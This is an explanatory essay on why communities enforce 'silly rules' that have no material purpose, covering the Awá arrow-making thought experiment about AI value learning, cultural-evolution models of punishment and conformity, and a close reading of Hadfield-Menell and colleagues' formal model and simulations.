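# Arbitrary rules and how communities learn to enforce norms

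## Norms, bystander enforcement and rules with no visible purpose

Social norms are the informal rules by which members of a group judge one another's conduct, such as what to eat, how to greet an elder and when to give up a seat on the bus. Many of them protect people. A norm against reckless driving, for example, makes the road safer for everyone else. Others, such as dress codes and many food taboos, have no apparent material effect, yet people follow them carefully and punish those who don't. Since 2018 a small group of researchers in law and computer science has been developing an explanation for these seemingly pointless norms, which they call "silly rules". They took up the subject partly because they wanted to know how a machine could learn a human community's rules by watching it.

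### The arrows of the Awá

The Awá are hunter-gatherers of the Brazilian Amazon who came into contact with mainstream society from the 1970s. Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010), in *Ontology of the self and material culture*, reported on fieldwork among them between 2005 and 2009. By then the Awá had lost many of their traditional technologies, especially the women's, but the men still made arrows even as shotguns spread. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, based a thought experiment on this ethnography.

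The men spent four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow was 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, depending on its owner's height, and was buried with him. The men used only dark feathers. They smoked every part of the arrow over a grill, then kept the finished arrows warm in smoke at all times, unless they bundled them up and stored them in the rafters of a hut. Smoking the wood may make the shaft harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers seems to do nothing, and the arrows work cold. The men shot most of their game with a shotgun, yet they made far more arrows than they needed. Over one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used 9 of them.

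Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns arrow-making by observing these men. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Such a system might work out which steps help make a working arrow and drop the rest, which is presumably what its designers wanted. It would then make a few arrows at a time, leave the feathers unsmoked, store the arrows cold and use whatever feathers were available.

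One man in the village made his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mocked him for it. According to the ethnographers, he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village, and they took his strange arrows as another sign of his loss of "Awá-ness". Women use bright feathers to make the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals, and the Awá associate such feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors. They associate making fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity, so the use of smoke probably has a meaning too. The efficient machine would make perfectly good arrows while breaking rules that the Awá regard as moral.

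A learner interested only in arrows would ignore some of the evidence it needs. Watching arrows fly can teach it what makes them fly, but not that other people treat the colour of the feathers as their business. It could learn that only from seeing people mocked for using the wrong colour, and it would discard the mockery as irrelevant to the task.

The evidence that these practices are rules is thinner than the story makes it sound. Much of the argument depends on how one village treated one man, whose odd arrows may have been a result of his isolation rather than its cause. Some of the apparent waste could also be insurance, since a hunter doesn't know in advance which trip will need forty arrows. Hernando and colleagues concluded that neither function nor symbolism alone could explain the arrow-making, and that it was part of being an Awá man. That is a theory about identity, and it leaves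 open how much the other villagers' disapproval influences the practice. This matters less for the thought experiment, because if disapproval has any influence, the machine has missed it.

### What a norm is, and who enforces it

A norm, in the sense this thought experiment uses, is a group's shared classification of an action as acceptable or not, backed by sanctions from its members. The idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2018 paper, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, set out to explain how a legal order could exist with no state to enforce it. In their account, people must share a scheme that classifies some actions as wrongful, and must largely refrain from those actions because they expect others to punish them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe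 social norms in the same terms and add that the evaluation must belong to the community, so that one can expect any representative member to share it. A single Awá man's dislike of bright feathers would be a matter of taste, but it becomes a norm when the whole village dislikes them and mocks the man who uses them.

Sanctions can range from a raised eyebrow to imprisonment or complete exclusion from the community, as Hadfield said in a 2020 talk that appears in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* The theory focuses on who imposes them. In third-party punishment, a bystander sanctions a violation that did not harm him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the distinctive feature of human groups. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) adds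 that voluntary third-party punishment has been human groups' main means of enforcement throughout history.

Enforcement falls to bystanders mostly because victims are too weak to do it alone. Hadfield and Weingast show this with a model of two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. The seller can sometimes cut corners at a buyer's expense, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to trade in the next round. The seller loses too little to be deterred if only the cheated buyer stays away, but cheating stops being worthwhile if both do. Deterrence therefore depends on the other buyer giving up a round of trade even though she wasn't cheated.

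She will join the boycott only under certain conditions. She has to know that the other buyer classifies the seller's act in the same way, or she may end up boycotting alone. A private sense of right and wrong isn't enough, because Hadfield and Weingast assume that the two buyers privately disagree, as reasonable people do, about what counts as a breach. Some public source therefore has to settle the matter for both. She also has to find that the public classification protects the things she cares about often enough to make up for the lost trade. Another motive, which is important for silly rules, is that joining the boycott shows the others she still thinks the arrangement worth keeping. If she lets a breach pass, they will infer that nobody can count on collective punishment any more, and the deterrent collapses. The collapse is abrupt because the model has only two buyers and needs them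 both. A village can presumably survive a few people who ignore breaches, but its members also have to judge how many of their neighbours would act.

People seem to watch all the time for how others respond when someone breaks a norm. In an interview for *Community Perspective*, AI2050's series about researchers it funds, Hadfield gives the example of passengers on a bus. On their way to work, they also notice how the others respond when somebody uses foul language, or when nobody gives up a seat for a pregnant woman.

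In medieval Iceland, classifying acts as wrongful was almost completely separate from enforcement. From about 930 until they accepted the rule of the king of Norway in 1264, Icelanders had no king and no executive. At an assembly every June, an official called the Lawspeaker recited and clarified the law, but he had no power to enforce it. A man who won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, with whatever help he could arrange or hire. *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) treats Iceland, gold-rush California and the medieval merchants as cases where private people had to coordinate punishment among themselves. Unlike the two buyers in the paper's model, Icelanders had a recognised authority, the Lawspeaker, who could say which acts were wrongful when opinions differed.

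Iceland is good evidence that a group can have common rules without a common police force, but weaker evidence about why uninvolved people would help enforce them. The Icelander who enforced a judgment was the injured party, and a helper who took payment had a motive that an unpaid villager scowling at a stranger does not.

Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, who take their disputes to their elders. The researchers asked people whether they would help a goat's owner collect compensation if the elders had ordered the thief to pay three goats. Respondents said clearly that they would feel less obligation to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing their meeting in all the villages. Hadfield's team was still analysing the data when she described it, and people who tell an interviewer they would help may not do so in practice. Still, the answers fit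 the model's premise that bystanders care whether everybody else will recognise a classification.

### Important rules and silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide rules by the material effects of obeying them. A rule is important if following it directly benefits someone else or protects the person who follows it. Speed limits are the standard example, because a driver who keeps to them lowers other people's risk of an accident. Köster and colleagues also count a taboo on a poisonous food as important because it protects the eater, though it would not have qualified under the 2018 definition, which considers only benefits to others.

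A silly rule is one that people enforce although following it has no direct material benefit for anyone. Examples include a requirement to cover one's head in public and a convention about what colour to wear to a funeral. Breaking such a rule may cause real offence and bring punishment, but the offence exists only because of the rule. Since the violation materially harms no one, only bystanders can enforce the rule. Some people who punish a speeding driver may be protecting their own children, but people who object to the wrong colour at a funeral have no such motive.

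The word "silly" is deliberately provocative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their own label shocking. It describes only a rule's material effects, not what the rule means to people. To the Awá, the feathers concern spirits and ancestors, and a devout woman who covers her head would be astonished to hear that the practice is trivial. Part of what the theory has to explain is why people who follow silly rules usually take them seriously.

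The division is clear in principle but hard to apply in the field. Köster and colleagues describe some Latin American groups whose cooks add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. When asked why, the cooks can generally say only that it is their tradition. The ash increases the body's ability to absorb niacin, a vitamin that helps prevent pellagra, a disease that begins with diarrhoea and dermatitis and can end in dementia and death. To a visitor, ash in the maize and smoke on the feathers look like the same kind of custom. The cooks are no better able to tell them apart, because the harm from leaving out the ash comes long after the meal and has no obvious connection to it. Food taboos appear to be universal and to vary a great deal from place to place, and they seem to include both useful and arbitrary rules.

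A rule can also change type while the behaviour it governs stays the same. In September 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, Hadfield pointed out that wearing a face mask was "not silly at all", whereas a year earlier she would have broken an unwritten rule by going out in one. The rule against masks had been about appearances, but within months the virus made wearing one a matter of other people's health. A machine that had learned in 2019 which face coverings people found acceptable would have classified them correctly without having learned what that acceptance depended on.

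### Why enforce rules that protect nobody?

Köster and colleagues were surprised to find that, in some circumstances, their results went against what they call the intuitive hypothesis, that a group would be better off without silly rules. The reasoning behind the hypothesis is that people who enforce rules do so at some risk to themselves. A buyer who boycotts loses trade, and someone who rebukes a stranger on a bus risks a quarrel. Enforcing an important rule at least brings some benefit, even if largely to people who kept quiet, but enforcing a silly rule brings none. Complying with silly rules also takes effort, as the Awá men's stock of unused arrows suggests. A group that dropped its silly rules would therefore be expected to have more time and goodwill left for the rules that matter, and its shorter list of rules should be easier for newcomers and children to learn.

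Groups may keep such rules for several reasons, one being that the rules mark who belongs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules help people learn how reliably a group enforces its norms. A person deciding whether to trust her neighbours wants to know whether they will stand up for her if someone cheats her, but serious wrongs may be too rare for her to find out from those. Rules about clothes and greetings apply every day. If people reliably correct small breaches that hurt nobody, she has some reason to think they would act on a large one. If they stop bothering, she learns that early enough to protect herself. In their formal model, this advantage appears only when the silly rules are easy enough to follow and enforce.

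Köster and colleagues add that silly rules provide practice in enforcing norms. People have to learn to punish the right person for the right act without losing too much themselves. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a 2026 study, starts from the finding that informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, which suggests that newcomers can learn them. A group with more rules gives its members more chances to learn how to punish.

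The claim is therefore that silly rules help a group learn and sustain enforcement, and that the important rules benefit as a result. It applies to a group's rules as a whole and cannot explain any single one. For example, it cannot explain why the Awá require dark feathers, since a rule requiring bright ones would work equally well as long as breaches were easy to see and correct.

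## Theories of why pointless rules survive

Long before anyone proposed that silly rules teach people about enforcement, researchers in cultural evolution could explain how a rule like the Awá's requirement of dark feathers might last for generations. The most general explanation relies on little besides punishment. If enough neighbours will make trouble for a man who uses bright feathers on his arrows, he will use dark ones, whether or not they make a better arrow.

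### Punishment can keep almost any rule alive

In their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, the cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson mainly wanted to explain cooperation. Returning favours can sustain cooperation in small groups, but models of reciprocity predict that this fails among more than about ten unrelated people. Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can sustain cooperation in larger groups, and that it can sustain behaviour that helps nobody just as well.

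Someone deciding whether to follow a rule weighs the burden of following it against the punishment they expect from neighbours for breaking it, and complies if the punishment is worse. The rule's benefit to the group plays no part in the decision, because one person's compliance hardly changes that benefit and people who break the rule enjoy it too. A useless rule therefore gets as much compliance as a useful one, provided it is no harder to follow and people punish violations as severely.

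Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, give a formula for the condition. In a group of N people, a share p punish violations. Each act of punishment costs the violator an amount ρ, people who mean to punish fail to do so with a small probability e, and following the rule costs C. Complying pays when

N × p × (1 − e) × ρ > C

Their model also includes a benefit B that cooperation brings to the group. Compliers and violators receive the same share of B, so it cancels out of this condition when one payoff is subtracted from the other.

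A pointless rule can survive if enough people punish those who break it. In a hypothetical village of 50 people, everyone must wear a hand-dyed black cloth at a yearly ceremony for the dead. Making the cloth takes each person 5 hours a year. Each villager who enforces the rule scolds anyone who comes without the cloth, and each scolding is as unpleasant as half an hour of extra work. With 30 enforcers, skipping the work saves 5 hours but brings scoldings as unpleasant as 15 hours of work, so everyone makes the cloth. The village spends 250 hours a year on cloth that does nothing for it, yet no villager can gain by stopping alone. With 8 enforcers, the scoldings are equivalent to only 4 hours of work, so people stop making the cloth. The tipping point is about 10 enforcers, so the same village could end up with or without the rule, depending on how many enforcers it started with.

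Real examples in *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* include food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting, a harmful practice that the same logic can sustain. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* explains a related result from game theory. When people deal with one another repeatedly, any outcome they might agree on with enforceable contracts can also be an equilibrium without them. A great many arrangements are therefore possible, and there is no way to predict which one a society will settle on. On this theory, the Awá require dark feathers because of a historical accident.

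### Who pays to punish

Enforcing the rule also puts the scolders in the village at a disadvantage. Suppose each scolding takes a quarter of an hour, and people who intend to wear the cloth forget it one time in a hundred. On average, there is then one forgetful villager for every two ceremonies, and a scolder spends seven and a half minutes a year on scolding. A neighbour who dyes her cloth but never scolds anybody saves that time and is otherwise just as well off. Henrich and Boyd call people who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others second-order free riders. If people copy whoever does best, the scolders gradually disappear, and eventually people stop wearing the cloth.

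*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models by Boyd and Richerson of how punishment can persist. In one, punishment turns shirkers into cooperators. If a punisher gains more from their extra cooperation than she loses by punishing them, punishers, non-punishing cooperators and shirkers can coexist indefinitely. Otherwise, punishment dies out. Krasnow and colleagues developed this idea in simulations where agents could punish some of the time and moved between overlapping groups. Both punishment and cooperation evolved easily.

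Enforcing a silly rule can't directly benefit the enforcer. A villager who spends a quarter of an hour scolding a man into wearing black cloth gains nothing from what he wears. She might gain a reputation as somebody not to cross, but the benefit would come from her other dealings.

In Boyd and Richerson's other model, people also punish anyone who fails to punish, so staying silent about a violation is no longer an advantage. Punishment can then stabilise any behaviour, including obedience to silly rules. But Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people punish non-punishers. Someone also has to take on the burden of punishing those who stay silent, someone else has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on. Henrich and Boyd thought that such an endless series "seems like a mathematical trick".

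Enforcing a silly rule is less of a burden when people do it together, though some burden remains. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, described in a Scientific American blog post, group members punish cheaters collectively, much as the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model boycott the seller together. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field data suggesting that people accept the burden of punishing non-cooperators even in one-off encounters.

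### How a little conformity can sustain punishment

Henrich and Boyd's own answer is that people also copy whatever most others do. In their model, people imitate those who do well, which works against enforcers, and they imitate the majority, which favours enforcers so long as most people enforce. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight people give to the majority. If a share p of the population has some habit, that share changes by

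Δp = p(1 − p) × [(1 − α) × β × (payoff difference) + α × (2p − 1)]

where β scales the payoff difference to lie between −1 and 1. When nearly everyone has the habit, the last term is close to α, and the habit survives if α outweighs what people lose by having it.

Without punishment, conformity can maintain costly cooperation only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider that unrealistic, because nothing new could ever spread in such a society. Conformity can maintain punishment at a much lower α, because punishers lose something only when somebody slips, which is rare. The minimum α is roughly e × φ/ρ, where φ is what a punisher loses by punishing. In the village, that is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

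If villagers also scold people who failed to scold, the minimum weight on the majority needed to sustain this second layer of enforcement drops to a quarter of one per cent, because nobody needs to act unless one person forgets the cloth and another lets it pass. Each further layer halves the figure again, so any weight on the majority, however small, will stabilise some layer. That layer then makes it worthwhile to enforce the one below, and so on down to the rule about the cloth. The halving depends on the size of the village. In a town of several thousand, somebody would forget at almost every ceremony, so extra layers would help very little.

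Conformity can also sustain a rule when punishment alone is too weak. If the cloth took 30 hours to make, scoldings from the whole village, worth just under 25 hours, would not be enough to make people wear it. They would still wear it if α were above about 0.15. Henrich and Boyd suggest that something similar may explain why Americans pay more tax than fear of punishment would justify, and why they wait in line.

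The evidence for conformity is less secure than the model's mathematics. Henrich and Boyd concede that much of the older research fails to separate copying the majority because it is probably right from copying it to avoid looking odd. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, notes a recent critique of the idea that people are biased towards the most common behaviour. But the model needs only a slight tendency to conform to sustain enforcement, so considerable doubt about the strength of that tendency doesn't rule it out. The model also explains the absence of a rule as easily as its presence, since a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is stable too.

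### Signs of membership

Most societies have rules about clothing, but as Heyes observes, the items they prescribe or forbid range from penis sheaths to powdered wigs. Rules that differ this much between societies could show who belongs to which group. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) discuss the theory that silly rules are signals of group membership that require little effort and make it easier for members to cooperate.

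A trader who meets a stranger can see his hat but not how he treats his debts. If people who wear that kind of hat grew up with the same rules about debts as she did, she can guess what they can expect of each other. The style of hat doesn't matter as long as it differs from what the neighbouring groups wear.

A signal that is easy to send is also easy to fake. A swindler has reason to fake it, but someone who only wants to trade with people who share his customs does not, because a deal with someone whose customs differ would go wrong for him too. Having several rules makes faking harder. A swindler with an even chance of getting each rule right passes a single test half the time and ten tests about once in a thousand attempts.

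The theory that pointless rules survive as signs of membership fits the Awá, who took one man's bright feathers as a sign that he was losing his Awá-ness. It fits less well with rules that people keep at home, where no stranger is watching. It also explains scolding poorly. If the black cloth were only a sign of membership, villagers would have reason to be wary of a man who came without it, but little reason to spend a quarter of an hour correcting him unless they wanted to keep him in the group.

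### Traditions that nobody can take apart safely

Putting ash in maize is a good example of causal opacity, in which people follow a practice without knowing whether or how it works. Köster and colleagues point out that many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution. The solution, made with ash or lime, protects them against pellagra.

A cook who wanted to find out whether the ash in her maize mattered would have to leave it out for months, during which her family would seem well. If a rash then appeared, she could blame the season, another food, an illness going round the village or an offended ancestor. If the family was eating plenty of meat that year, nobody would fall ill, and she would conclude that the ash was useless. European farmers took up maize without treating it with alkali, and pellagra became common among poor people who ate little else.

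A sensible cook who can't tell which of her rules matter keeps them all. Suppose she follows 20 kitchen rules that each take 2 hours a year, and only one of them matters, but dropping that one would cause 1,000 hours of illness. Dropping a rule at random saves 2 hours but carries a 1 in 20 chance of the illness, an expected loss of 50 hours. She should drop a rule only if she thinks the chance that it matters is below 1 in 500.

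The by-product account holds that silly rules survive because people inherit them along with the important ones. Köster and colleagues add that children copy and moralise even the irrelevant parts of what adults do, as one would expect if people learn traditions whole. Punishment probably makes the silly rules harder to separate from the important ones, because neighbours who scold a cook for leaving out the ash also prevent the experiments that could show which rules matter.

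### Would a group gain by economising?

Köster and colleagues accept that silly rules survive partly as membership signals and partly as by-products. They object that neither account explains why these rules are so abundant, since a society could save effort by keeping fewer markers and fewer inherited customs.

The objection that wasteful rules should disappear assumes that something removes them, and it isn't obvious what would. Nobody manages a village's rules, and a villager who stops following one on their own gets scolded. A rule could still disappear through a collective decision to drop it or through competition between groups. Henrich and Boyd expect groups that maintain cooperation with less punishment to do better, partly because people imitate prosperous neighbours.

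Competition between groups puts little pressure on a rule that takes little labour. If each of the 50 villagers works 2,000 hours a year, the black cloth takes up a quarter of one per cent of the village's labour. A neighbouring village without the rule would be richer by that amount, but one good harvest would hide the difference. Twenty such rules would take up 5 per cent, which is harder to hide. Competition might therefore remove the silly rules that take a lot of labour and leave a fair number of those that take little. By this reasoning, the four or more hours a day that Awá men spend making arrows looks like too much to go unnoticed, though nobody knows how much of that time goes on the parts that have no practical use.

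The economising argument is fairly strong against the membership account. Each additional rule halves a swindler's chance of passing as a member, so an eleventh rule adds almost no protection. A group might need different markers for different situations, since people can see a hat across a field but notice table manners only at dinner. Still, a few for each situation should be enough.

This objection is weaker against the by-product account, because people can't selectively drop silly rules if they don't know which ones are silly. This defence works best for food and medicine, where the effects are slow and hard to trace. It is less convincing for dress and greetings, because villagers can see that people in the next valley wear white to funerals and live just as long. Some beliefs would survive that comparison, such as the belief that ancestors take offence only at their own descendants.

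This doesn't count against the theory that punishment keeps rules in place, because that theory doesn't require the rules to benefit anyone. But it doesn't predict that silly rules will be abundant either. It is consistent with a group having two silly rules or two hundred. To judge whether the real number is too high, we would need to know roughly how many silly rules groups have and how burdensome they are, and Köster and colleagues give neither figure when they make the objection.

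The proposal that silly rules survive because they help a group also needs some process that favours beneficial rules. Showing that the rules help doesn't explain how the group came to have them, unless groups with such rules grow faster, attract more imitators or notice the benefit.

### Accounts in which silly rules do some good

The two remaining accounts hold that silly rules are useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the rules provide information about enforcement, while Köster and colleagues think they provide practice at it.

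The theories lead to different predictions about how many silly rules exist, how they change, and what happens when a group abolishes them. Most of the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms, not forecasts the theorists made.

| Account | How many silly rules a group has | When they change | What happens when a group abolishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, with some conformity (Boyd and Richerson; Henrich and Boyd) | Any number, with cheap rules lasting longer than expensive ones | Rarely, then quickly once too few people enforce them | The group saves effort and loses nothing, provided everyone stops together |
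| Signs of membership | A few for each kind of encounter, and more where outsiders have reason to pretend | When outsiders copy them, or when groups split or merge | People adopt a new sign, or find it harder to tell whom to trust |
| By-products of tradition | Many where effects are slow and hard to trace, few where neighbours' experience shows that a rule makes no difference | When somebody discovers what a practice does | Usually nothing, but occasionally disaster, if the rule turns out to have been important |
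| Information about enforcement (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | More where rules are cheap to follow and enforce | When following or enforcing them becomes too costly | People become less sure whether others would act on a serious wrong |
| Practice at enforcing (Köster and colleagues) | More where breaches of important rules give too little practice | Their content can change freely if the amount of practice stays the same | Newcomers learn to enforce more slowly, and compliance with important rules suffers |

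## A formal model of silly rules as information about enforcement

If silly rules provide information about enforcement, they should do so in offices as well as in villages. *We're going to live in a world of bots* (Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an assistant who emails to arrange a phone call. In many workplaces, the assistant can expect criticism for leaving out "best regards", although the words do nothing to help arrange the call. A newcomer can use colleagues' reactions to the omission to decide whether to stay for dealings in which more is at stake.

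Hadfield developed this idea into a formal model with two graduate students. *Legible Normativity* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), an abstract for a conference in Montreal that June, claimed that members of groups with many silly rules learn more quickly and accurately whether others enforce the important ones. The full paper, which also tells the story of the Awá arrows, followed later that year, and a slightly revised version came out in 2019.

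### The rules of the game

The group has a fixed list of rules, which every member knows. Members meet repeatedly in pairs, and each meeting falls under one rule picked at random from the list. A third person, the scofflaw, decides whether to obey that rule. Scofflaws come from outside the group, a simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable. One member of the pair is the victim, who suffers if the scofflaw breaks an important rule, and the other is the bystander.

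Members are of two types, which never change. A punisher always acts against a violation when she is the bystander, and a non-punisher never does. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each member chooses to stay or to quit. Quitting pays 0.
2. Chance pairs up the members who stay and picks a rule for each pair.
3. Punishers pay a cost c to announce that they will act against a violation, and the others see the announcement.
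4. Chance makes one member of each pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. Everyone learns whether the rule is important or silly.
6. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if she is not.
7. Under an important rule, the victim gains R if the scofflaw obeyed and loses R if he did not. Under a silly rule, she gains and loses nothing.

Nobody carries out a punishment in this game, because scofflaws break rules only in front of bystanders who won't punish them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest thinking of victims as always protesting, but succeeding only when a bystander joins in. This structure comes from Hadfield and Weingast, in whose model a cheated buyer also needed the other buyer to join her boycott. The announcement in step 3 comes from the 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in which group members could signal their willingness to punish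 a free rider, as ScienceBlog's *Coordinated punishment leads to increased cooperation* explains.

A punisher gains nothing from her own readiness to punish, because she benefits from membership only when she is the victim and her partner is a punisher. A non-punisher benefits in the same way without incurring c, so non-punishers are always at least as well off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Boyd, Gintis and Bowles for the result that signalling stops non-punishers from free riding, but nothing in the payoffs of their own model does so. Free riders do no damage in the model only because nobody can change type.

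The payoff formulas in the paper do not match its description of the game. Write t = 1 for a punisher and t = 0 for a non-punisher, with B for the bystander and V for the victim. The 2019 version then prints

victim's payoff = (2t_B − 1)R − (2t_V − 1)c

bystander's payoff = (2t_B − 1)c

Under these formulas, a punisher gains c as the bystander and loses c as the victim. Since she is in each role half the time, she would lose nothing on average by signalling, and the simulations, in which high signalling costs destroy groups, would make no sense. The prose is clear that punishers incur c and non-punishers incur nothing, so it is better to follow the prose over the formulas. But the prose is ambiguous about when punishers incur c. In the order of play, they do so before they know their role, but according to another sentence, only bystanders do. A punisher incurs c in every interaction on the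 first reading and in half of them on the second.

### What members believe about one another

Members know the rules, the payoffs and how often each kind of rule comes up, but not θ, the share of the group who are punishers. Each member's belief about θ is a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Her estimate of θ is α/(α + β), and each new partner adds one to α if the partner is a punisher and to β otherwise.

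Two members can have the same estimate with very different confidence. Tallies of 30:20 and 1.2:0.8 both give an estimate of 0.6, but if each member then meets a non-punisher, the first member's estimate falls to 0.59 and the second's to 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the first tally for a member of a long-established group, and the second for someone whose confidence in the group has been shaken. Under the beta distribution, the first member sees about an 8 per cent chance that fewer than half the group are punishers, and the second about 36 per cent.

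The threshold is one half because a victim gains as much from being protected as she loses from being cheated. A member is the victim in half of her important interactions, so each one is worth (2θ − 1)R/2 to her on average, before any signalling cost. That is positive when more than half of the group are punishers. If she lost more from being cheated than she gained from being protected, she would need a larger majority.

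A member whose estimate drops just below a half may still do well to stay, since she will learn more and can leave later. This is an optimal stopping problem in which quitting is final, because someone who has left learns nothing that could change her decision. A real villager who moved away might hear from a cousin that things had improved and come back. Avoiding a mistaken departure therefore matters more in the model than it would in such a village.

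### Adding silly rules without taking time from important ones

The density of a group, d, is the share of its interactions that fall under silly rules. At a density of 0.9, a member has on average nine silly interactions for every important one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that these nine come on top of the important one, and that all ten happen in the time a group without silly rules would take to have one important interaction.

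They build this in through the discount factor γ, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each round that a member has to wait for it. If E is the average gain from an important interaction, a group without silly rules offers a member gains worth E/(1 − γ) in total. In a group with silly rules, only a share 1 − d of the rounds brings any gain, so with a discount factor γ_d the total is (1 − d)E/(1 − γ_d). Proposition 1 gives the value of γ_d at which the two totals are equal:

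γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

For example, if γ is 0.99 and d is 0.9, then γ_d is 0.999. Important interactions are a tenth as frequent per round, but each round of waiting discounts later gains by only a tenth as much, so both groups offer gains worth 100E.

The adjustment protects the gains, but a punisher's losses from signalling still grow with density. She loses c in every round, so for each important interaction she loses c/(1 − d), which is 10c at a density of 0.9 and 20c at 0.95.

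### When signalling is free

If c is zero, members learn from silly interactions without losing anything. The value of perfect information is how much better a member would do if she were told the true θ than she does by learning as she goes. By Proposition 2, when c is zero, this value shrinks to zero as density approaches one. In a group where almost every rule is silly, members therefore do almost as well as if they had known from the start how many punishers there were.

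The model can be used to calculate the most that information about enforcement could be worth to a member, though the paper does not do this. A member with the shaky tally of 1.2:0.8 would expect to gain 0.1R per important interaction if she stayed in the group whatever she saw. If she knew θ in advance, she would leave the groups with too few punishers and expect to gain about 0.18R. Information is therefore worth at most about 0.08R per important interaction to her, which is nearly as much as her expected gain from always staying.

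The proof uses a simple plan that any member could follow. She stays for a trial period of 1/√(1 − d) rounds, observes who is a punisher, and then decides permanently whether to stay. As d approaches one, the trial grows without limit, so her estimate of θ becomes arbitrarily accurate. The expected number of important interactions during the trial is (1 − d)/√(1 − d), or √(1 − d), which shrinks to zero, and so does her risk from staying that long. At a density of 0.99, the trial lasts 10 rounds and includes on average a tenth of an important interaction. At 0.9999, it lasts 100 rounds and includes a hundredth of one.

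The best plan must do at least as well as this one and can't do better than knowing θ in advance, so its value approaches that of perfect information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that when signalling costs are negligible, a member will prefer a group with many silly rules. The proposition covers only the limit, but the conclusion is reasonable at lower densities too, because a member can always ignore free information.

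### How silly rules help a worried member

A small example shows the advantage of density. Its numbers are calculated from the model's rules and do not appear in the paper. Suppose that 60 per cent of the group are punishers, R is 1, and something has shaken a member's confidence, so that her tally is 1.2:0.8. She should stay in the group, but she doesn't know that.

In a group with no silly rules, her next interaction is an important one. There is a 40 per cent chance that her partner is a non-punisher. If so, her estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and she expects to lose 0.1 on each further important interaction. She can check whether she was unlucky only by risking another one.

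In a group with a density of 0.9, her first partner is just as likely to be a non-punisher, and her estimate then falls just as far. But only one interaction in ten is important, so the expected loss from staying for one more is much smaller, at 0.01, plus c if she is a punisher. It makes sense for her to stay and learn more. After ten interactions, her estimate will be below a half only if four or fewer of her partners were punishers, which has about a 17 per cent chance of happening.

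The same calculation applies when the worry is justified because only 40 per cent of the group are punishers. The table gives the chance that a member's estimate is below a half if she stays to watch and nobody else leaves. A timestep is the time in which she expects to have one important interaction.

| True share of punishers | Time | No silly rules | Density 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 timestep | 40% | 17% |
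| 60% | 10 timesteps | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | 1 timestep | 60% | 63% |
| 40% | 10 timesteps | 63% | 97% |

After ten timesteps, a member of the dense group has met a hundred partners and is very likely to be right in either case, while a member of the group without silly rules has met ten and is often wrong.

A punisher has to weigh this against what she loses by signalling. With 60 per cent punishers, she gains 0.1 on average from each important interaction, and at a density of 0.9 she loses 10c to signalling for each one. She is therefore worse off overall if c is above 0.01, or above 0.02 if only bystanders bear the loss. If a victim of cheating loses eight hours' work, a c of 0.01 is a little under five minutes. That is a long time to spend showing disapproval of somebody's hat, but not absurdly long. The limit of 0.01 falls as the density of silly rules rises, and is 0.005 at a density of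 0.95.

### Three simulations

Proposition 2 does not apply when signalling has a cost, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations. For each combination of settings, they simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members, with R = 1, and recorded how many members remained over time. They counted a group as surviving while it had at least two members.

The baseline was a stable group in which 60 per cent were punishers and members had the confident tally of 30:20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined 20 signalling costs with 20 densities. Silly rules only did harm here, as denser groups lost more members and were more likely to collapse. At a signalling cost (c) of 0.02, high-density groups collapsed quickly, while those with the lowest density kept their size throughout. As c fell, denser groups began to survive.

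Silly rules reduce only the punishers' payoffs, and the group depends on punishers to enforce its rules. At a density of 0.95 and a c of 0.02, a punisher loses 0.4 for every important interaction and gains 0.1, so she should leave at once. Non-punishers lose nothing and have no reason to follow her yet. Once the 60 punishers have gone, the 40 remaining members meet only one another, and after eleven such meetings even a confident member's estimate is below a half. Burdensome silly rules would therefore destroy a group by driving out the people who enforce its rules. This is an inference from the payoffs, because the paper reports the collapses but not who left first.

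The baseline also limits what the model can support. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models learn norms, cites the model and a later paper for the claim that silly rules are "essential to the stability of the normative system". But in simulated groups that were stable and whose members knew it, silly rules were never essential and often made the group collapse. They helped only when members had become unsure of one another.

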